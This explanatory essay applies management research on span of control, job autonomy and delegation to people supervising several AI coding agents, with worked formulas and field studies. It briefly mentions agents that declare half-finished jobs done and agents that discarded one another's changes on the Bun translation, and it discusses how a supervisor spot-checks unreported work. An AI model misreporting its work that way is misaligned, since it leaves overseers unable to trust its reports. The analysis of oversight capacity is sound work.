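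A wide span of control is therefore weak evidence of how much discretion people have. Assembly-line workers belong to some of the largest units and have almost no choices to make. Mintzberg and fifty of his university colleagues also worked under a single dean, with no department heads, but they had a great many choices to make. The factory used rules in place of supervision, and the university relied on long training.

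Later researchers found Woodward's pattern again but doubted that the type of production caused it. Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, studied 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey. The size of the operation and the complexity of the tasks explained most of the variation in how many people first-line supervisors oversaw, and the type of production explained little more.

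These studies describe the spans that organisations choose, which may not be the spans that work best. In *The Southwest Airlines Way*, Jody Hoffer Gittell (2006) describes a study that also compared results. It covered 12 months of flight departures at nine sites run by Southwest, American, Continental and United. She measured how well twelve groups of staff, from pilots to cabin cleaners, communicated and shared goals and knowledge, which she calls relational coordination. She compared this with time at the gate, staff time per passenger, complaints, lost bags and late arrivals, after adjusting for differences such as flight length.

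Gittell's *Engaging Co-Workers in Relational Leadership* reports that airline sites with more supervisors per worker had better quality, faster turnarounds and higher productivity. Each supervisor oversaw an average of 8.7 workers at Southwest and 33.8 at American. Gittell had expected the airlines with the best coordination to need the fewest supervisors. Many scholars and managers at the time believed that companies should remove supervisors to give frontline staff more freedom, and American had spent a decade doing so.

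Her interviews suggest why. A supervisor at American told her there was only time for "the bad apples". When a flight was late, supervisors there concentrated on deciding which group to blame. Southwest's supervisors loaded bags alongside their staff, asked what had caused a delay and coached them on avoiding the next one. In *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance*, Gittell concludes that narrow spans improved performance because they improved coordination among the workers themselves.

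Nine sites are too few to separate the effect of the span from Southwest's other distinctive practices, such as hiring for teamwork, keeping job boundaries flexible and assigning an operations agent to each departure. Its supervisors also did frontline work, so some of the benefit may have come from having more people to load the plane.

Meier and Bohte had a much larger sample and found the opposite. They studied 678 Texas school districts from 1994 to 1997, where each school administrator oversaw 13.8 teachers on average. After they controlled for teachers' pay and experience, class size, spending, and pupils' race and poverty, districts with wider spans had slightly higher test scores. Each additional teacher per administrator was associated with a score 0.11 points higher, so a district one standard deviation above the average span (3.3 more teachers) would score only about 0.36 points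 higher. The model's typical error was nearly 7 points. This is good evidence that narrow spans did not help much in these schools, but only weak evidence that wide spans raised scores.

They also tested Woodward's view that the most successful firms have spans close to the average for their type. In Texas, the districts with spans furthest from the model's prediction did slightly better. Districts that lost more teachers had fewer teachers per administrator, which fits what Gulick had expected about staff turnover.

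Supervisors may matter more when workers depend more closely on each other, which would explain the difference between the airlines and the schools. Teachers have similar training and spend most of the day in separate classrooms, whereas any of the twelve groups preparing an aircraft can delay all the others. Car assembly is more like preparing an aircraft, and El-Khalil and El-Kassar (2016) found that defects, lost production and most injury rates worsened at Chrysler, Ford and General Motors plants as each supervisor oversaw more workers.

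In a 1969 laboratory experiment that Mintzberg describes, Carzo and Yanouzas varied the span of control while keeping the number of people the same. They gave two fifteen-person organisations the task of estimating demand for a product in seven areas and deciding how much to order. One organisation had four levels, with two people under each manager, and the other had a single president over fourteen people. They took about equally long, but the four-level organisation made more profit. The researchers thought this was because several people had re-examined each decision on its way up.

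### Supervisors who handle only the exceptions

The economist Luis Garicano offered a general explanation for differences in span in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). His model treats an organisation as a way of making good use of knowledge that is costly to acquire. It works as follows:

1. Workers meet problems as they produce. Some problems are common and others rare.
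2. Learning to solve a problem takes time and effort, so workers learn only the common ones.
3. A worker who meets an unfamiliar problem passes it to a supervisor, who knows more and does no production work.
4. Each question uses some of the supervisor's time, even if the supervisor doesn't know the answer and has to pass the problem further up.

Suppose workers pass up a share *q* of their problems, and each one costs the supervisor a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem. One worker then uses *hq* of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can serve

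n = 1/(hq)

workers. If workers pass up half their problems and each takes the supervisor a quarter as long (*q* = 0.5, *h* = 0.25), each worker uses an eighth of the supervisor's time and the span is 8. If they pass up a fifth and each takes a tenth as long (*q* = 0.2, *h* = 0.1), each worker uses a fiftieth and the span is 50.

Under the model, American and Southwest can have very different spans without either being mistaken. Standard procedures and better training reduce *q*. Good records reduce *h*, because the supervisor spends less time finding out what happened. Unfamiliar, interlocking work raises both. But the formula doesn't include the value of coaching, which takes a supervisor's time now and reduces *q* later. A manager who used the formula to justify the widest possible span could end up with workers who never learn to solve more problems themselves.

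The model also predicts that workers will solve more problems on their own when technology makes knowledge easier to get, but can learn less and leave more decisions to those above them when it makes asking easier. Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen tested this with data on American and European manufacturers in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). Software that gave people information was associated with more autonomy and wider spans of control, while internal communication networks were associated with less autonomy. This fits the theory, but companies choose their software and their structure together, so the technology may not have caused the differences.

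Ide and Talamàs put AI into this hierarchy in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In their model, computing power creates AI agents that all have the same knowledge. If that knowledge is basic, the agents take over routine production and more people move into solving problems the agents can't. If it is advanced, the agents become the problem solvers and people move towards routine work. Autonomous AI produces more output than AI that can only advise, but its gains go mainly to the most knowledgeable people, while advisory AI helps the least knowledgeable most. These results are theoretical and depend on the assumption that whoever is doing the work knows when to ask for help.

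### How many robots or drones?

Engineers who study robots reached a similar formula by a different route. Neglect time is how long a machine can be left unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used the two in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005) to estimate how many machines one person can run:

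machines per operator = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each machine can run alone for 45 minutes and each intervention takes 5, the operator can attend to nine others before the first machine needs help again, for a total of 10. If the operator has to review the work properly and each review takes 15 minutes, the total falls to 4.

Garicano's formula gives the same answer. A machine that needs 5 minutes of attention in every 50-minute cycle uses a tenth of the operator's time, so one operator can run ten. Both calculations assume that the supervisor is busy every minute, that requests never coincide and that switching between delegates takes no time.

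Real operators can oversee fewer machines than the formula predicts. Cummings and Mitchell's *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) adds three kinds of delay to the formula for drones. A drone may have to wait because the operator is dealing with another one (a queue), is working out what this drone was doing (switching), or hasn't noticed that it needs help (lost situation awareness). In their simulation, these delays cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would lower the ten machines above to about three and six.

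The third kind of delay is the hardest to remove, because an operator who deals only with exceptions has less reason to keep track of everything else. Better software can shorten the queue, and a good summary can make switching easier.

Cummings and Guerlain measured the decline directly in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007). They asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight, handling 8, 12 or 16 at once. Performance and situation awareness were clearly worse with 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall seriously once operators are busy about 70% of the time. By that rule, an operator should run seven of the ten machines.

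Queueing theory helps explain why the limit is so far below 100%. In the simplest model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the average handling time, where *u* is the share of time the operator is busy. With 5-minute interventions, a machine waits about 12 minutes if the operator is busy 70% of the time, but 45 minutes at 90%, which is as long as the machine could safely run alone. The model assumes a large pool of machines and so exaggerates the delay for ten machines, but waits still lengthen sharply as the operator's spare time runs out.

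### Several AI agents at once

By early 2026, some programmers were running about as many agents as the simple formula allows. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, wrote in January that he ran five copies in his terminal and another five to ten in a web browser. He knows the tool unusually well and works for the company that sells it, so his habits show what an expert can do rather than what is typical.

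The programmer Simon Willison described a tighter limit in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* (2025). He could run several agents at once but could review and accept only one significant change at a time. He gave the other agents work that needed little of his attention, such as research, small repairs and experiments whose code he didn't intend to keep. He also found code quicker to review when he had specified it in detail. In Garicano's terms, he kept *h* low by choosing which tasks to delegate.

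A supervisor can oversee fewer AI agents when they work faster. Suppose a person spends an hour on each problem and passes up one in five, and the supervisor needs six minutes to answer. This is the case with a span of 50. An agent that works eight times as fast finishes a problem in seven and a half minutes, but the supervisor still needs six minutes per question, so *h* rises from 0.1 to 0.8 and the span falls to about six.

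Those six agents do as much work as the 50 people, and the supervisor answers ten questions an hour either way. The number of agents is therefore a poor measure of the supervisor's load. Doubling an agent's speed adds as many questions as adding a second agent, unless the faster agent also needs less help.

Idle agents are also cheaper than idle people. An employee who waits an hour for an answer still draws wages, and a drone burns fuel, but an agent that has paused to ask a question costs almost nothing. A principal can let these questions pile up and answer them later. The danger is that an agent will carry on when it should have asked, for example by declaring a half-finished job done. Such mistakes make *q* look lower, and the supervisor's span wider, than they really are.

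To catch them, the supervisor has to inspect some of the work that the agents didn't refer upwards. In the example with a span of 50, workers solve 80% of problems without asking. If the supervisor checks a quarter of those, and each check takes as long as answering a question, checking takes as much total time as answering. The span falls from 50 to 25. If the agents work eight times as fast, the span falls from six to three.

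A supervisor can get round this limit by adding another layer of supervision, as Sumner did on the Bun translation by having separate copies of Claude review the changes. These reviewers play a role like that of the middle managers in the Carzo and Yanouzas experiment, except that copies of one model may miss the same errors.

Data from software companies suggest that human review was already a bottleneck in 2025. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, analysed records from more than 10,000 developers for *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025). Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes, but review time rose by 91%. Their developers also handled 47% more changes a day, which means more switching between tasks. Changes were much larger on average, and bugs per developer rose by 9%. Most of these developers were using AI assistants rather than several agents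 at once, so the figures don't measure how many agents one person can supervise.

Supervising AI also seems to be tiring. Boston Consulting Group researchers surveyed 1,488 US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (*Harvard Business Review*, March 2026). Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue than those with little. Reported productivity rose when people went from one AI tool to two, rose less with a third, and fell after that. However, workers rated their own productivity, and the survey counted tools, each of which can run many agents. Those who used four or more tools may also have already had more demanding jobs. A trial like the missile experiment that randomly assigned people to supervise two, four or eight agents, and planted known faults in the work, would show how much of the decline comes from the supervision itself.

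## Does more autonomy make people work better?

A supervisor with many delegates can't watch any of them closely, so a wide span often gives people more freedom than anyone planned. Psychologists who study job design ask whether that freedom improves the work. They call it autonomy, which usually means the freedom to decide how and when to do a task. This is close to the discretion a principal grants.

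Interest in job autonomy began as a reaction against simplified jobs. In the early twentieth century, engineers such as Frederick Taylor divided work into small steps and moved decisions from workers to managers. Mücke (2024) recounts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Unknown about Job Autonomy* that simplification often left workers less satisfied and more likely to be absent or quit. Some companies responded with job enrichment, which returns decisions to the person doing the work.

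### The job characteristics model

The best-known theory of why enrichment should work comes from Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*. They describe a job by five characteristics:

- Skill variety is the range of skills the job uses.
- Task identity is how far the person completes a whole piece of work, such as assembling an entire product.
- Task significance is how much the work affects other people. Tightening nuts on aircraft brakes has more of it than filling boxes with paper clips, even if the two jobs need similar skill.
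- Autonomy is the person's freedom to schedule the work and choose the procedures.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows whether the person is doing it well.

In the theory, the first three make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes people feel responsible for the result, and feedback tells them what the result was. When people care about a task and learn that they did it well through their own efforts, they will want to do well again. Hackman and Oldham expected this to raise motivation, satisfaction and the quality of work, especially among people who want to learn and develop in their jobs.

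They combined the five ratings into a motivating potential score:

score = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Each rating runs from 1 to 7, so the score runs from 1 to 343. Suppose the new employee who is moving customer accounts to a new database rates the job 5 for variety, 7 for identity and 6 for significance, which average 6. Autonomy is 5, and feedback is 1 because the first quarterly invoices won't go out for two months. The score is 6 × 5 × 1 = 30.

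According to the formula, more freedom does little for people who can't see how their work turned out. Raising this employee's autonomy to the maximum of 7 would lift the score only to 42. If the manager instead had the employee compare last quarter's invoices from both databases, and feedback rose to 4, the score would be 120. A job rated 1 on feedback and 7 on everything else scores 49, which is less than the 64 of a job rated 4 throughout. If the 1 were for variety instead, the job would score 245.

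Hackman and Oldham's own data gave no particular support to multiplying the ratings. They surveyed 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations and compared several ways of combining the five ratings. Adding all five predicted motivation and satisfaction slightly better than their formula did, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.67 against 0.46 to 0.63. Multiplying all five did slightly worse than either. They considered the differences too small to matter in practice, and noted that multiplying ratings also compounds the errors in them. But the comparison is a weak test of what happens when feedback is nearly absent, because a sum and a product rank most jobs similarly unless many jobs have a very low rating on at least one of the five.

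Later research also cast doubt on the reasoning behind the formula. *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007) combined 259 studies covering 219,625 participants. According to Mücke's summary, the results strongly supported the role of meaning, but felt responsibility explained only part of the link between autonomy and performance, and there was little support for the idea that feedback works by giving people knowledge of their results. Hackman and Oldham had already found that felt responsibility was about as closely related to each of the other four characteristics as to autonomy. They suggested that a high autonomy rating may partly reflect how complex a job is overall.

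### How closely autonomy and performance are related

In Hackman and Oldham's survey, autonomy correlated at 0.51 with satisfaction with opportunities to grow, 0.38 with general satisfaction and 0.31 with motivation. It correlated at only 0.19 with performance as rated by managers. Autonomy therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in satisfaction with growth but less than 4% of the variation in rated performance.

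Part of this gap arises because employees rated their autonomy and their satisfaction on the same questionnaire, so someone in a good mood could score both highly. Mücke cites an experiment by Ostroff and colleagues in which correlations were 32% lower when people gave their two sets of ratings a month apart than when they gave both at once. A reduction of that size would lower the 0.38 correlation for general satisfaction to about 0.26, much closer to the figure for performance.

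Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show a similar pattern. Knowt's *Integrating Motivational, Social, and Contextual Work Design Features*, a set of study notes on Humphrey and colleagues' paper, reports that the five characteristics have an average correlation of 0.41 with job satisfaction and 0.39 with motivation. Together, motivational features of jobs explained 34% of the variation in satisfaction and 25% of the variation in subjective ratings of performance. Mücke reports that autonomy was the only one of the five that Humphrey and colleagues found to be significantly related to objective measures of performance. This favours autonomy, but it also suggests that subjective ratings overstate how productive enriched jobs are.

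Mücke and Anja Iseke later pooled 370 studies of autonomy and performance, with 195,890 participants in 36 countries. They found a moderate positive relationship, which held after they accounted for support from colleagues and for how positively people viewed themselves. Freedom to make decisions was linked to better performance mainly through higher motivation, and freedom over scheduling mainly through lower strain.

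The evidence is less clear for teams. Ryu, Neubert and Gonzalez-Mulé (2022), in *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat*, note that earlier studies had found inconsistent links between a team's autonomy and its effectiveness. The evidence is more favourable for whole workplaces. In a nationally representative survey of British workplaces, DeVaro, Li and Brookshire (2007), in *Analysing the job characteristics model*, found that autonomy was associated with higher labour productivity and product quality.

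Most of this evidence can't show that autonomy causes good work, since managers are likely to give more freedom to people who already perform well. Farh and Scott (1983), in *The experimental effects of "Autonomy" on performance and self-reports of satisfaction*, complained that the job characteristics model had inspired many correlational studies but very few in which researchers deliberately varied a characteristic and measured performance. Job enrichment programmes can't easily isolate the effect of autonomy either, because they usually change several features of a job at once.

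The evidence on stress is more consistent, although it relies heavily on people's own reports. Mücke cites seven meta-analyses, published between 1986 and 2015, in which people with more autonomy reported less strain. Robert Karasek proposed in 1979 that control over one's work protects against the strain of heavy demands. If so, autonomy should help most when demands are heaviest, but reviews have found much weaker evidence for this. Mehmood, Hamstra and colleagues found in *Job autonomy as a double-edged sword* that autonomy was good for performance but made it harder for employees to detach from work.

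### When autonomy does harm

Claus Langfred reported an exception in a 2004 study of self-managing teams. Teams whose members trusted each other tended to monitor each other less, and teams that combined high trust and little monitoring with high individual autonomy performed worse. A likely explanation is that members who work separately and never check on one another can duplicate work or make parts that don't fit together, and the team finds out too late to fix these problems.

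Teams can also overreact when trust falls, so lowering trust is not a remedy. *The downside of self-management* (Langfred, 2007) argues that self-managing teams may respond to conflict by unintentionally reorganising themselves inefficiently. A quarrel lowers trust, and members then restrict each other's freedom and arrange the work so that they depend on each other less. The new arrangement may suit the task poorly because it was made in response to the quarrel. Teams that can redesign their own work therefore need someone to check occasionally whether the design still makes sense.

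Langfred and Moye (2004), in *Effects of task autonomy on performance*, propose a model that helps explain why autonomy has such varied effects. In their model, autonomy can improve performance in three ways. It can increase motivation, let workers use information their manager lacks, and fit the structure of the task and the organisation better than central control does.

Each of these benefits depends on a condition that may not hold. An employee who doesn't want more responsibility may find it a burden. If the manager knows more than the employee, autonomy gives the decision to the less informed person. And if team members' choices affect one another's work, giving each member more freedom can make their work harder to coordinate, as it seems to have done in Langfred's teams.

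People can differ widely in how they respond to autonomy. Hackman and Oldham compared the quarter of employees who most wanted to develop at work with the quarter who wanted it least. Autonomy and felt responsibility correlated at 0.59 in the first group and 0.11 in the second. Mücke and Iseke also found that autonomy reduced strain less in countries where people accept large differences in power.

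Autonomy has drawbacks even when it improves performance. Humphrey and colleagues, quoted in the trade publication PLANSPONSOR, warn that it can raise pay and training requirements, which social support does not. It can also make misconduct easier to hide. Mücke mentions research in which employees given more power by their leaders were more willing to conceal bad news on the organisation's behalf if they faced serious obstacles in their jobs. A principal who relies on the delegate's own reports would be slow to notice such concealment.

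### Which of the benefits could apply to AI agents?

Some of the proposed benefits of autonomy are motivational and depend on how the work feels to the person doing it, while the others are informational and depend on who knows what and when they find out.

| Kind | How autonomy could improve a person's work | Counterpart in an AI agent's output |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational | A sense of ownership leads to more effort | None established |
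| Motivational | Work feels more meaningful | None established |
| Motivational | Control over the work reduces strain | None established |
| Informational | The person uses details the manager doesn't have | Plausible, if the details are still in the agent's context or notes |
| Informational | Work continues without waiting for an answer | Plausible, and larger relative to a short run |
| Informational | The person acts on results and learns from them | Plausible within a run; later runs need a record |

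Motivation can change people's output even when their discretion stays the same. *Work Matters* (Grant, Fried and Juillerat, 2012) describes an experiment that gave newly hired fundraising callers a stronger sense of how their work helped others. These callers obtained twice as many pledges in their first week as a control group.

Researchers could run a similar test on an AI agent by giving it the same tasks, tools and permissions each time and varying only whether the instructions describe it as responsible for the result. If the work improved, the wording would be useful to the principal, but the improvement would be no reason to let the agent decide more, because it would have happened without any extra discretion.

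The meta-analyses therefore can't predict how much an agent's work would improve with more autonomy. Mücke and Iseke found that autonomy improved people's performance mainly by increasing motivation, and secondarily by reducing strain. They compared only these two mechanisms, so their analysis doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better use of information. Agents might gain something from autonomy if better use of information explains most of the remaining benefit, but if it explains almost none, the human evidence gives no reason to expect a gain.

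The principal can divide decisions according to who has the local knowledge, rather than set one level of autonomy for the whole task. In the database case, the agent has read the code and knows which records don't fit the new format, so it is well placed to choose how to convert them. But the manager may remember that someone promised a customer an odd discount by telephone. The agent couldn't learn that from the code, however capable it is, so it should ask about the discount.

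Waiting for answers delays the agent proportionally more than the employee. Suppose ten questions come up during the migration and the manager takes half an hour to answer each. If work stops every time, the employee's 40 hours become 45, while the agent's five hours become ten. With the deadline a week away, the agent would still finish in plenty of time. The case for letting it decide alone is stronger when many other jobs are waiting for the result, or when the manager might not see a question until the next morning.

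Feedback matters for both people and AI agents, for partly different reasons. In the job characteristics model, feedback lets people take satisfaction in having done well. An agent can use a failed test to correct the program. Without such a signal, an agent with wide discretion may repeat a wrong choice throughout the job. So it is still sensible to improve feedback before giving agents more autonomy, as the formula implies, even though the formula did no better than simple addition in people. An agent's exact score would be meaningless, because nobody has calibrated the formula on agents.

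The argument that autonomy helps people learn is harder to apply to AI agents. Parker (2014), in *Beyond motivation*, argues that job design should serve people's development and health as well as their motivation. An employee who struggles through an unfamiliar migration may do the next one better, so a manager can reasonably accept some mistakes as part of training. An agent's mistakes bring no such benefit unless someone saves the lesson for later runs.

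Much of the original reason for job enrichment doesn't apply to AI agents. Companies enriched jobs because narrow, repetitive work led to dissatisfaction, absence and resignations, and these problems have no established counterpart in agents. A principal can give an agent one small, tightly prescribed step after another, or reduce its discretion between runs, without worrying about morale. The remaining objection to simplifying the work is that someone must know the right steps in advance, and the principal often doesn't when the work is unfamiliar.

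Langfred's finding about teams may apply to AI agents better than the general advice to give people more freedom, because the finding was probably caused by poor coordination, which can also affect agents. When Sumner's agents discarded one another's changes during the Bun translation, he forbade only the commands responsible. The agents kept their discretion over how to translate the code, where a choice in one file was less likely to destroy the work in another.

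The value of local knowledge is the most promising part of job design research for AI agents, but surveys that ask people how much freedom they have measure it poorly. Field experiments that vary how much officials and managers may decide measure it better, because they can show how costs and results change when the decision moves to someone who knows more about the case.

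## When does it pay to let the person closest to the task decide?

The person closest to a task usually knows the most about it, but may not want exactly what the principal wants. Economists treat delegation as a trade-off in which the principal gains the use of the delegate's knowledge but has to accept a decision shaped by the delegate's preferences.

### A road repair with a biased engineer

Bengt Holmström introduced the standard model of this trade-off in 1977 (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). Suppose a county has to repair a road and knows only that the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $1 million. An engineer who has seen the road knows the right amount but would like to spend $100,000 more, perhaps because she cares more about roads than about taxes. Economists call this difference the delegate's bias, *b*, which here is 0.1 in millions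 of dollars.

In the model, the loss from a wrong decision is the square of the error, so overspending by $200,000 is four times as bad as overspending by $100,000. If the engineer has no discretion, the county does best to spend $500,000 whatever the road looks like, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she has full discretion, she always overspends by $100,000 and the loss is *b*², or 0.010, so the county does much better to let her decide, despite her bias, than to fix the budget.

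The county can do slightly better still by letting her spend what she likes up to a cap of 1 − *b*, or $900,000. The cap makes no difference if the road needs less than $800,000. If it needs more, she spends exactly $900,000, which is the average of what such roads need. With a lower cap the county would spend too little on them on average, and with a higher one too much. The average loss is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3,

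or about 0.0087. The first term covers roads that need less than $800,000, where she still overspends by the full $100,000. The second covers the rest, where the error ranges from $100,000 too much to $100,000 too little.

Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, proved that no other rule does better in this model, even one that sets the budget partly at random. If the county keeps the decision and only asks the engineer for advice, she has a reason to exaggerate, so the county discounts her figures and loses some of her knowledge. They also showed that, even if a neutral mediator passes on her advice, the loss is at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3, or 0.030 in this case, which is three times the loss from full discretion.

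| Bias | Fixed budget | Full discretion | Discretion up to the best cap | Advice only (lowest possible loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias is below 0.25, the county does better to let the engineer spend whatever she likes than to ask for her advice and then decide. At 0.3, full discretion is worse than a fixed budget, but discretion up to a cap is better than either. At 0.5, the county can't benefit from the engineer's knowledge and may as well set the budget itself.

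How much discretion the county should give depends as much on its own uncertainty as on the engineer's bias. Suppose an earlier survey has narrowed the right amount to a range of $200,000. A fixed budget in the middle of that range has an average loss of 0.0033, compared with 0.010 for full discretion. In this model, discretion is worth giving only if the bias is less than half the width of the principal's range of uncertainty. A principal should therefore give more discretion when the delegate knows much more than the principal does, and less when their aims are further apart.

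Laussel and Long (2019) reach a similar conclusion about voters and politicians. A constitution should allow a wider range of policies when the state of the world is more uncertain. Voters also don't know what a politician will prefer, so the best limits include both a floor and a cap. A floor also suits a delegate who tends to do too little, such as an AI agent that reports half-finished jobs as done. Requiring every existing test to pass sets such a floor.

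It is sometimes better to leave gaps in the range of permitted options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single range without gaps is best when the parties' aims are sufficiently aligned. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, give the example of a jury that is unsure whether a defendant committed murder. Jurors may be tempted to compromise by convicting on a lesser charge, so the judge tells them to convict only of an offence they agree took place. Anesi and Seidmann also find that when only a few situations are possible, a small increase in bias usually shifts the permitted options without removing any. The link between bias and discretion is therefore less regular than in Holmström's version.

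A gap in the permitted budgets can also encourage a delegate to do research. Suppose the engineer hasn't seen the road yet and inspecting it takes effort. Without an inspection, she would choose $600,000, the average need plus her bias. If the county forbids budgets close to that figure, she has more reason to find out whether the road needs more or less. Ball and Gao show that in this situation the principal may even prefer a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one. An unbiased engineer who hasn't inspected the road would choose the same budget as the county, so banning it hurts them both equally. If she is slightly biased, their preferred budgets differ, and the county can ban hers with less harm to itself.

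These models don't include time. A longer task can increase both how much more the delegate knows than the person delegating and how far their aims differ, so its length alone doesn't determine how much discretion is best.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) study delegates who have to find things out. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A principal who hasn't studied a delegate's proposal will usually approve it, because choosing another option blindly could be worse. The delegate then has real authority, even though the principal keeps the right to overrule.

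In their model, the principal and the delegate each put effort into learning which projects are worthwhile. The delegate makes this effort for the chance to see a good project adopted. But a principal who has learned enough will choose her own favourite, and the delegate's effort is then wasted. The delegate therefore tries less the more often the principal is informed.

A case with invented numbers shows how this can hurt the principal. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and the delegate's favourite is worth 80 to her on average. If nobody ever overrules the delegate, he finds a project 80% of the time, and this rate falls in proportion to the principal's chance of being informed. If that chance is *E*, her expected gain is

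100E + 80(1 − E) × 0.8(1 − E).

A principal who never looks into the projects gains 64. Suppose she learns enough to decide for herself 20% of the time. If the delegate kept trying as hard as before, she would gain about 71. But he tries less hard and finds a project only 64% of the time, so her gain falls to about 61, not counting the time she spent. She would have to know enough to decide for herself about 44% of the time to gain 64 again.

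Aghion and Tirole contrast this with checks for misconduct such as embezzlement or tax evasion, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking makes people behave better. The county can audit the engineer's receipts as often as it likes without discouraging her from looking for a cheaper repair, but it would discourage her if it regularly replaced her plan with its own.

A principal may therefore benefit from being too busy to interfere. In the model, subordinates work harder when an overloaded superior can't overrule them often, so the best span of control is wider than it would be if their effort were fixed. Garicano's argument for wide spans instead depends on how much of the supervisor's time each question takes. A principal can also build a reputation for stepping in only on important matters, or let work start without approval and stop it later only if continuing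 would do more harm than reversing it.

A principal who can overrule a subordinate may also learn less from him. If their aims differ enough, the subordinate does better by withholding information that would help the principal decide. Giving him formal authority removes this reason to withhold it, because the principal can't then use the information to overrule him.

Aghion and Tirole discuss time in terms of how urgent a decision is. In their example, the delegate proposes a product that will sell until something better replaces it, and every week the principal spends investigating is a week without sales. The longer the product will sell, the longer she should investigate, and if it will soon be obsolete, she should look at the proposal briefly or not at all. The time the delegate spent preparing the proposal doesn't affect her choice.

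Aghion and Tirole support their theoretical argument about initiative with examples rather than measurements. The argument also depends on delegates wanting to see their own choices adopted. AI agents aren't known to have a similar motive, so the main drawbacks of checking them often are likely to be the time it takes the principal and any delay to the work. Holmström's trade-off applies to AI agents more easily, because it requires only that the agent knows something the principal doesn't and that its choices differ from the principal's in some consistent way.

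### Controlling behaviour or controlling outcomes

A principal who delegates a task can either prescribe the method and check that the delegate follows it (behaviour control), or leave the method open and judge the result (outcome control). The management scholar William Ouchi argued in the late 1970s that the choice depends on whether the principal knows which steps lead to a good result, and whether anyone can measure that result.

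| | The principal knows the right steps | The principal doesn't know the right steps |
|---|---|---|
| The result is easy to measure | Either kind of control works, as in packing boxes | Control outcomes, as in sales |
| The result is hard to measure | Control behaviour, as in aircraft maintenance, where a missed step may not cause an accident for years | Neither works well, as in basic research |

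In the last case, Ouchi thought organisations have to rely on choosing and training people who share their aims, which he called clan control. In Holmström's terms, they reduce the bias because they can't check the decision.

In the 1980s, Kathleen Eisenhardt connected these ideas to the economics of delegation. She pointed out that outcomes depend partly on luck, so judging people by outcomes makes them bear risks they can't control. If the county judges its engineer by whether the road survives the winter, a severe frost could cost her a bonus she had earned. Eisenhardt also expected principals to rely more on behaviour control in long working relationships, because they get to know the delegate and can judge behaviour more easily. That prediction is about the length of the relationship rather than the length of the task, and a long relationship can consist entirely of short tasks.

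According to the business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Aghion and Tirole cite, General Electric's head office in the 1980s gave little attention to the managers of mature businesses and controlled them through budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where the products were new and good financial targets were harder to set. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a better measure of performance gives the delegate more real authority, because a well-rewarded delegate finds more projects and the principal has less reason to investigate them.

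Bonuses have no obvious equivalent for AI agents, but the distinction between behaviour and outcomes still applies. On the Bun translation, Sumner controlled behaviour when he banned certain version-control commands, and outcomes when he ran the old tests on the new code. He could ban the commands because he had seen what they did, but he couldn't have specified the right translation of every file without doing much of the work himself.

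### Who should decide in a government office?

Five field studies give some idea of how large these effects are, although none directly tests whether longer tasks call for more or less discretion. The best evidence that moving a decision can save money comes from Pakistan. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) report an experiment they ran with the government of Punjab in 26 districts, involving 600 procurement officers, who buy goods for government offices. They shifted authority to these officers from the monitors who approve their purchases, and separately tested financial rewards for good performance.

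Giving procurement officers more autonomy, without performance pay, lowered the prices they paid by 9%, with no loss of quality. Autonomy worked better where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but this led to lower prices only where monitors caused delays. Performance pay had little effect except under monitors who approved purchases promptly.

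Holmström's model has only two parties, whereas here a monitor, who may have aims of their own, approves the officer's purchases for the government. The government is choosing whether the officer or the monitor, both imperfect delegates, should have the final say. The 9% saving is therefore an average for one set of monitors. A government whose monitors approve purchases promptly should expect a smaller saving from autonomy and might get more from performance pay.

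VoxDev's *Autonomy – not rules – may be a government's best weapon in the fight against corruption* concludes that governments that check purchases less beforehand should audit them rigorously afterwards. It also warns that greater autonomy might in time attract dishonest officers. An experiment on people already in the job can't rule this out.

The researchers measured prices and how officers spent their time, but did not compare long purchases with short ones. The important delay was the wait for approval. A purchase that takes an afternoon to arrange can wait months for a signature, so discretion can greatly help with even a short task when the approver is slow.

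In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2013) studied larger pieces of work in Nigeria's civil service. They used independent engineers' assessments of the completion and quality of 4,700 projects. Most were construction projects, such as roads and buildings, according to the IGC, the research centre that published the paper. They also surveyed management practices in the 63 organisations responsible for the projects.

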